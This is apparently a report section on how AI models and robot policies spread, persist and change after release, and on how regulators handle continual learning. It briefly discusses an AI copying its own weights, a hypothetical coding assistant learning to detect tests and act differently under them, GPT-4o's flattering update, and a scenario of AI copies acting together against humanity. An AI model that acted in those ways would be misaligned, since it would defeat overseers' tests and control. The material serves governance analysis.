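Few of these robots do factory work. By Counterpoint's figures, 33.6% went to entertainment, 27% to research and data collection, 19% to guiding people in public places, 12.8% to manufacturing and 4.9% to logistics. Smart Analytics Global puts "industrial and commercial" uses above 70%. Counterpoint's shares also add up to about 70% if entertainment counts as commercial and research is left out. None of the counts shows how many robots run a learned policy rather than fixed routines or remote control.

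Company targets are a poor guide to deliveries. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, forecast about 5,000 Optimus humanoids for 2025. Tesla accounted for nearly 5% of the 16,000 humanoids installed worldwide that year, or at most about 800, according to Counterpoint figures reported in Bug's *Globalne instalacije humanoidnih robota dosegle su 16.000 jedinica*. UBTech, a Chinese maker, raised its 2026 target for one series of robots to 5,000, according to 杨 (2026) in *Counterpoint：2026 年上半年全球人形机器人出货量同比增长近 300%*. It delivered only about 1,000 humanoids of all kinds in the first half of the year.

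Musk wants Tesla to make 20,000 Optimus robots a week by the end of 2027, according to ETV Bharat's *Tesla Starts Optimus Robot Production* (2026). That is nearly as many humanoids as Counterpoint counted worldwide in six months. Tesla's report for the second quarter of 2026 still listed both Optimus production lines as under construction. By October the line in Fremont, California, had started, but Tesla did not say how many robots it had built, according to Infobae's *Tesla inició la producción de su robot Optimus* (2026).

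The first Optimus robots will mostly collect training data. Teslarati's *Tesla reveals Optimus Academy, where robots teach themselves* reports that Tesla plans to have 10,000 to 20,000 of them practise tasks because, unlike with its cars, it has no large fleet in use to learn from. Tesla expects to deliver robots to other companies around the end of 2027. The hands are still the hardest part to design, and loading a new checkpoint does not repair worn gears.

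### How weights and abilities spread

Most copies of the leading closed models run on servers that the developer owns or rents. The developer can add copies quickly where it has spare chips. It can also stop them all, because customers receive only the outputs.

Developers who release a model's weights openly give up that control. Anyone can download the file, run it, change it and publish the result, usually on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. In 2025, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg studied 1.86 million models on the site and traced many of them back to the models they came from. They found that licences tended to become more permissive from one generation to the next, sometimes against the terms of the original, and documentation tended to get shorter. A user who downloads a distant descendant may therefore not learn about a restriction or a known fault in the original.

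These derivatives also make a model harder to find. A website that blocks the original file by its hash would not detect a rounded or fine-tuned version.

Open-weight models are usually somewhat less capable than the best closed ones. Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that they were about three months behind on average. If the gap stays that small, keeping a model closed delays the spread of its abilities but doesn't prevent it. *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* argues that if good results require much more computation for each answer, both open-weight models and the protection of closed weights would become somewhat less important, because fewer people could afford to use the models fully.

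A model's abilities can also spread without its weights, through distillation, in which another model is trained on its outputs. In 2023, researchers at Stanford University trained a 7-billion-weight version of LLaMA on 52,000 examples written by one of OpenAI's models, for less than $600. The resulting model, Alpaca, followed instructions much like OpenAI's model. A later study at the University of California, Berkeley, found that models trained this way often picked up the larger model's style but not its factual knowledge.

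Later models trained on another model's output learned more than its style. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, trained smaller models on about 800,000 examples, most of them written by its reasoning model R1. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude to train their own models. A developer can close such accounts, but whoever collected the examples can still train on them, and the resulting model would keep working even if Claude were switched off.

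Weights can also be stolen. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, said in an interview with Rodriguez that security experts at major laboratories had told him the laboratories were probably already compromised, though this is a second-hand account. An AI system with enough access could in principle copy its own weights to another computer, but it would need suitable chips there to run.

### Why a release cannot be undone

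In April 2024, a team at Microsoft released the weights of a language model called WizardLM-2 and withdrew them about a day later because it had not completed a required test for toxic outputs. By then, other people had downloaded the weights, and some republished them.

Even if nearly everyone cooperates, a few copies are likely to survive. Suppose each holder of a file independently has a 99% chance of deleting it when asked. The chance that at least one copy survives among n holders is

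1 − 0.99ⁿ

With 100 holders this is 63%, and with 1,000 it is 99.996%. Holders don't decide independently, but popular models have far more than 1,000 holders, and one surviving copy is enough to make any number of new ones. A developer or a court can still make a model harder to get by having it removed from large websites, and companies that fear lawsuits may stop using it.

Offline robots keep a faulty policy until an update reaches them. The maker could design the policy to stop working unless the robot renews its permission online every month. This would also disable robots in mines or disaster areas, where a connection is hard to get, and an owner who controlled the robot's software could remove the check.

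A developer can also bring back a model it has withdrawn from its own servers. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025, and many users complained. OpenAI restored the older model for paying customers within days, which was easy because it still had the weights. It then retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026.

### Keeping retired models

When a developer retires a model, it usually stops offering the model but keeps the file. In November 2025, Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of all its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. It also said it would interview each model before retirement and record any preferences the model expressed about future models. Its reasons included users' attachment to particular models, the value of old models for research, and the possibility that models have interests that matter morally.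 Anthropic did not promise to keep every model in service, because the cost grows roughly in proportion to the number of models.

*Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (Bostrom and Shulman, 2023) proposes preserving the states of AI systems, partly for reasons of fairness. These states may include the systems' notes and contexts as well as their weights. Early AI systems may have to work under tight restrictions for public safety. If developers keep copies of them, a later society could compensate them once the danger has passed.

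Preservation also has risks. Every archive is another place from which someone could steal the weights, and a later owner of the company might run a model that the earlier one had withdrawn for good reason. Some developers go further and publish the weights of older models, as xAI did with Grok 2.5 in August 2025, after newer versions had replaced it. Publishing the weights protects a model from being lost if the company fails, but nobody can then withdraw it.

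### What makes old copies fade

Large models need scarce hardware. Even at 4 bits per weight, a trillion-weight model takes up 500 GB, most of the memory of four H200 chips. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run a model of fixed size is growing 3.4-fold each year, while demand for tokens is growing about tenfold. If both trends continue, prices will rise, and few people will pay to run an old model when a newer one does more with the same chips.

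This protection weakens over time because chips improve and people compress old models further. It is also weaker for small models. A 4 GB file that runs on a laptop today will probably run on cheap devices for decades.

Most users switch when a better model appears, so old copies fall out of use faster than people delete them. If an old model can help someone do something dangerous, its remaining copies still can. Society may have stronger defences by then, such as repaired software, but only if people build them in time.

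A weights file can also outlast the software that runs it. Someone who finds one in thirty years will need the items that have to travel with the weights, and code that works on the chips of that time. For a popular open model, many people have copies of these items, and a programmer could rewrite the code from a published description. A private robot policy is easier to lose, because its maker may close without anyone keeping the software it needs. The policy also needs a robot with suitable joints and sensors, which wear out.

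### What follows if minds can be copied

*Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) considers AI systems that have minds and can do human work. If another copy would earn more than its hardware costs, the owner has a reason to make it. The population could then grow as much in a few years as a human population does in centuries. As a rough illustration, if 7 million digital workers grew 3.4-fold a year, Epoch AI's figure for growth in computing capacity, they would outnumber today's 8 billion people in just under six years. A human population growing by 1% a year would take about 700 years to increase as much.

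Shulman and Bostrom expect such growth to push wages down towards the cost of running one more copy. Epoch AI suggests that an hour of debugging by a software engineer might cost $50 to $100, while GPT-5 could do a comparable task for $1 to $10. If natural resources also became scarce, people who depended on wages might not earn enough to live on. Owners would also have a reason to delete older minds and give their hardware to newer ones, so a digital mind might have a very short life even though it could in principle run indefinitely.

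Cheap copying would also upset rules that depend on people reproducing slowly. In a town with 10,000 voters, anyone who could create 10,001 loyal minds with the right to vote would win every election. Bostrom and Shulman conclude that societies would have to either change the principle of one person, one vote or regulate the creation of such minds. A universal basic income would have a similar problem, since each new copy could claim a share. They also compare software piracy in such a world to kidnapping, because the stolen file might be a person.

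*AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a post on Holden Karnofsky's blog Cold Takes, applies the argument to conflict between AI and humans. Karnofsky imagines a system developed around 2036 that can do almost any intellectual work a person can do. He estimates that the computing power used to train it could run several hundred million copies for a year each, equal to 5 to 10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could earn money to rent more chips. He argues that even copies no cleverer than a capable human would be dangerous if they worked together against humanity, because there would be so many of them.

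His estimate depends heavily on how much more computation it takes to train a model than to run it. In the 30-trillion-token example, the computation used for training would run only about 57,000 copies for a year. Reaching 300 million copies would take about 5,000 times as many training tokens. *Implications of the inference scaling paradigm for AI safety* objects that the first human-level systems may be very expensive to run, so there would be far fewer copies at the start. The objection applies most to the early period, because better software and more chips could later bring the cost down.

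Current systems meet some of the premises behind these arguments.

| Premise | Current systems |
|---|---|
| Copies are exact and quick to make | Yes, for digital weights |
| Enough hardware exists for a huge population | Enough for millions of streams, though demand is growing faster than supply |
| A copy can do most human jobs | No, though models can do many computer tasks |
| A copy learns a job and passes on what it learned | Partly, through notes, adapters and central training |
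| Copies pursue a common goal against humans | Karnofsky assumes this for the sake of argument |
| Copies have experiences or interests | Unknown |

Copies with the same weights have similar faults and tendencies, though they do not necessarily share a goal, since each acts on its own instructions and context. Kokotajlo argues that if a few companies each run a million copies of their best models, about ten minds will make almost all the decisions. This is a reason to worry about a mistake in one widely used model even if its copies never communicate.

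Cold Takes' *Digital People Would Be An Even Bigger Deal* adds that whoever controls a digital community could make its political order very hard to change. Karnofsky imagines software that returns the community to an earlier state whenever a different leader or religion gains support. Operators can already do something like this to a single AI system by restoring an old checkpoint and deleting the notes the system has saved since. Whether doing so would wrong the system depends on whether it has interests, and Bostrom and Shulman think it is not obvious whether present systems are at all conscious.

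Growth would be slower for physical work than these arguments suggest, at least at first. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had about seven million digital workers in 2025. Tesla's Fremont factory would need seven years to build that many robots, even if Tesla reached its target of a million a year.

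## Testing and regulating models that change after release

A developer can test one copy of a model and apply the result to every identical copy. Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, in *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, describe a system's output as a random draw from

p(output | z, x)

where x is the input and z is the system's state: its weights, its stored notes and anything else it has kept from the past. If z never changes, the probabilities depend only on x. A test of one copy then holds for all of them, apart from rounding and differences between robots' bodies, and it still holds a year later. Copies that learn separately each have their own z, so a test of one is only indirect evidence about the others.

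### One approved model, 1,000 versions

Suppose a company tests a hospital robot's policy on 3,000 tasks and sees no dangerous fault. It can be 95% confident that such faults occur less than about once in 1,000 tasks. At one minute per task, the test takes 50 hours. The company then installs the policy on 1,000 robots, and each robot trains its own weights every night.

The company now has three options. In the table, a faulty version is one that would fail the 50-hour test.

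| What the company tests | Hours of testing | What a clean result shows, with 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Every version | 50,000 | Each version meets the original standard |
| 59 versions chosen at random | 2,950 | At most about 5% of versions are faulty |
| The learning process, in 300 simulated deployments | 15,000, simulated | At most about 1% of deployments produce a faulty version, if the simulation is realistic |

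Testing every version would not work if the robots learned every night, because each robot's weights would change before its test ended. Testing a sample can detect a common fault but will probably miss a rare one. If one robot in a fleet of 1,000 is faulty, a sample of 59 has a 5.9% chance of including it. The company would also have to draw a new sample after every round of learning. Faults may also spread between rounds. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* warns that copies with a shared memory could pass goals and values to one another.

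A test of the learning process stays valid until the company changes that process. Pacchiardi and colleagues favour this approach and propose simulated deployments with ordinary users and attackers, in which evaluators stop the learning at intervals to test the system. The records would then be used to train a monitor to forecast how a real copy will change.

Forecasts based on simulated copies might fail for two reasons. First, small differences between copies can grow. If each update multiplies the difference between two copies by 1.1, a difference of 0.001, too small to notice, exceeds 1 after 73 updates. Developers could instead choose learning rules that shrink the difference, for example by multiplying it by 0.9 at each update. Second, every simulated copy may settle into harmless behaviour even though some rare, untested series of inputs would lead to harmful behaviour. A single harmful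 run would prove that this danger exists, but developers can't rule it out however many copies they simulate.

The company could instead train one policy centrally and send it to every robot, so that one test would again cover the fleet. It would have to update the robots much less often than in the 16-robot experiment, to leave time to test each version.

### Do tests before release still count?

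The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative argues that learning during use undermines evaluation before release. A government institute that tests a model assumes that people will use the same model. If the weights change with every conversation, the institute's report no longer describes the model people are using.

The coding assistant CodeBot is an example of how this could happen without an attack. CodeBot might learn ways to break into computers from security researchers who discuss them for good reasons. It might also learn that users who object to a refusal usually have a legitimate purpose, and so refuse less often. It could also learn to recognise tests and behave more cautiously during them. Testing it continuously might make this worse, since it would learn from the tests too. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* adds that safety measures would lose the advantage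 of being applied last, because the model would keep learning in use.

An operator can test a model's changes before putting them into use. For example, a robot's recordings from the day can be used to train a separate copy overnight. A fixed set of tests, called an update gate, then determines whether the copy replaces the current version. The weights stay fixed between updates, so the latest test results apply to the version in use. If the operator also saves each version and its training data, investigators can trace a fault to a particular update and restore the previous version. The operator can also limit changes to an adapter and remove it to restore the approved weights.

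The Oxford proposals are similar. They include limiting how far a model may drift from its tested state, logging what it learns, separating the parts that learn from the parts that do not, and checking that the internal mechanisms behind refusals still work after each update. The Initiative concedes that none of these controls is fully developed, and that the leading models do not yet learn continually on a large scale. The disagreement is therefore mostly about how well such controls would work.

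A good gate would still let some harmful updates through. Suppose 1% of the 1,000 nightly updates are harmful and the gate catches 95% of them. Ten updates a night would then be harmful, and on average one would get through every two nights, or about 15 a month. If the gate also wrongly rejects 5% of the good updates, about 50 robots would lose that night's learning each night.

The evidence is best for rollback. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, partly using users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the model began to flatter people excessively. OpenAI restored the previous version within days. But the update had passed OpenAI's tests and a trial with some of its users, so neither check had prevented the problem. Pacchiardi and colleagues cite another side effect that few people would have thought to test for. Rewarding a "Nerdy" personality made a model mention goblins more often.

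Limiting which weights may change gives weaker protection than it seems to. In the compression tests described earlier, restoring one tiny layer to full precision rescued a failing policy, so a small part of a network can have a large effect. Refusals also share weights with other abilities, as the Oxford Initiative points out, so an engineer cannot simply freeze the "safety weights". Limiting how much the outputs may change looks more promising, although the experiments on forgetting gave conflicting results about how reliably such changes predict lost abilities.

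Pacchiardi and colleagues also suggest that a system should stop learning, or return to an earlier state, when a monitor can no longer predict its behaviour, but they have not tested this. In March 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology found that tests before release had become more sophisticated but monitoring after release remained underdeveloped, according to *AI's Measurement Trap* (Gasser et al., 2026). An operator who uses a gate today therefore depends mainly on having thought of the right tests.

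### The EU AI Act: learning within a plan

The AI Act covers systems that keep learning and systems that don't. Under its definition, reproduced in SpringLex's *Article 3 Definitions*, an AI system "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment". The strictest duties apply to high-risk systems, such as those that rank job applicants or form part of a medical device. Before selling one, the provider (usually the company that developed it) must complete a conformity assessment, which checks the system against the Act's requirements. For hiring systems and most other listed uses, the provider does the assessment itself, without an outside body.

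A system needs a new assessment after a substantial modification, which is a change that the provider did not plan in the first assessment and that affects compliance or alters the system's purpose. According to the European Commission's *Article 43* page, changes to a system that continues to learn do not count as substantial modifications if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation. *Recital 128* adds that the provider must have assessed them. The provider has to set limits on the changes and show that the system meets the requirements within those limits, so it is not enough to write that the model "will improve with use".

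The Act also requires providers of systems that keep learning to deal with feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence later inputs. Suppose a hiring model ranks applicants from one college too low. The employer hires few of them, so the next round of training data contains little that could correct the error. The provider must also monitor the system after release and report serious incidents. Recital 155 gives the risks from continued learning as one reason for this monitoring.

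*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from CERRE, a think tank whose corporate members include Apple and Microsoft, points out that providers can choose how broadly to define the first assessment. A broad plan allows more learning without a new assessment but requires the provider to justify more possible changes.

A user who makes a substantial modification becomes the provider of the modified system and takes on the provider's duties. In one of CERRE's examples, an employer buys a system for ranking job applicants, then feeds it staff records and uses it to decide promotions. The employer would probably be responsible for the new system. Responsibility is less clear if the employer only retrains the system each year on recent applications, which may change its accuracy for different groups. If the copy learns automatically, within limits the original provider planned, responsibility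 would most naturally stay with that provider.

Responsibility is harder to assign when one system uses another's output. CERRE describes a hypothetical hospital where a planned update changes how one system scores patients' risk before surgery. Two other systems use those scores to advise on anaesthetic doses and warn of complications. The update stays within its plan and the other two systems have not changed, but both may now receive scores outside the range their makers tested.

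These high-risk rules do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, delayed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. A system already on the market when the rules start to apply is exempt unless its design changes significantly, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The exemption also covers later units of the same type and model, as long as the design stays the same. It is unclear whether a year of learning counts as a design change.

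### Robots under the EU Machinery Regulation

Most of the AI Act will not apply directly to industrial robots, because the Omnibus moved machinery into a group of products that only a few of the Act's articles cover. The Commission must instead add equivalent AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. They must reflect the Act's rules on accuracy and monitoring, including the one on feedback loops, but they do not have to reflect Article 43, which contains the exception for planned learning.

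The Machinery Regulation applies from January 2027 and has rules for machines with "self-evolving behaviour or logic". A learning machine must stay within its defined task and movement space. It must record data on its safety-related decisions, and the maker must keep this data available for a year. It must be possible to correct the machine at any time. The maker's risk assessment must cover how the machine is meant to evolve. Neither the operator nor the machine's own learning may change settings or rules if this could create a hazard.

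Suppose a warehouse robot learns faster ways to pick up boxes. Its maker could let the gripping policy learn while separate, fixed software limits the arm's speed and reach. If a self-evolving network performs a safety function, such as detecting people, an outside body has to assess it, so the maker has a good reason to keep that network's weights fixed.

The regulation defines a substantial modification more narrowly than the AI Act does. A change counts only if the manufacturer did not plan it and it creates a new hazard or increases a risk enough to require further protective measures. The change can be digital, so installing new weights could qualify. A business that makes such a change takes on the manufacturer's duties, but a private person who modifies a machine for personal use does not.

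### Medical devices in the United States

Since December 2022, US law has allowed the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to authorise a predetermined change control plan together with a medical device. According to Sacra's *Governance for Continual Learning Systems*, the maker must specify what can change, how it will monitor the changes and how it will keep the device safe. In its guidance, the FDA also asks for a protocol for collecting data, retraining and testing, and for an assessment of the benefits and risks.

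For example, the maker of a program that finds strokes in brain scans might plan to retrain it for new scanners. The plan could require every new version to find at least 92% of the strokes in a fixed set of scans, and to do no worse than the old version for any age group. Under the plan, the maker can release a new version to hospitals without a new application only if it passes these tests.

The guidance allows updates that software installs automatically and versions adapted to a single hospital, but the plan has to describe them specifically enough for the FDA to review. Such a plan would be hard to write for a device that learned freely from every patient. A change outside the plan needs a new application if it could significantly affect the device's safety or effectiveness.

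The plan authorises only changes made by the maker. Under FDA rules, anyone who significantly changes a finished device's performance, safety specifications or intended use is a remanufacturer and takes on a remanufacturer's duties. A hospital that fine-tunes the stroke program on its own scans could therefore become responsible for the result.

### Memory that changes behaviour

The Oxford Initiative treats memory as a separate and easier problem, because an operator can delete a harmful document. Pacchiardi and colleagues treat the current context, stored notes and changed weights as one problem, since all three are part of z. They note that long contexts can already weaken a model's refusals. Being able to delete a note makes the damage easier to repair, but any test done before the robot wrote the note is still out of date.

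The AI Act's wording is not limited to changes in weights. Recital 128 describes learning as "automatically adapting how functions are carried out", which could include adapting through notes. CERRE suggests that regulators consider new data sources, revised system prompts and fine-tuning as possible modifications. A provider whose system keeps notes would be wise to cover those notes in its plan.

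The Machinery Regulation's phrase "behaviour or logic" is at least as broad. A robot that saves new arm movements in a library changes its behaviour even if its networks stay fixed, so the limits on its task and movement space would still apply.

The FDA's position is harder to infer. In a 2019 discussion paper, it called an algorithm "locked" if the same input always gives the same result. A device with fixed weights and a growing set of notes is locked under this definition if the notes count as input, but not if only the patient's new scan does. The maker should ask the FDA before relying on either reading, and should save the notes with each version record, because a hash of the weights alone would not show that the notes had changed.
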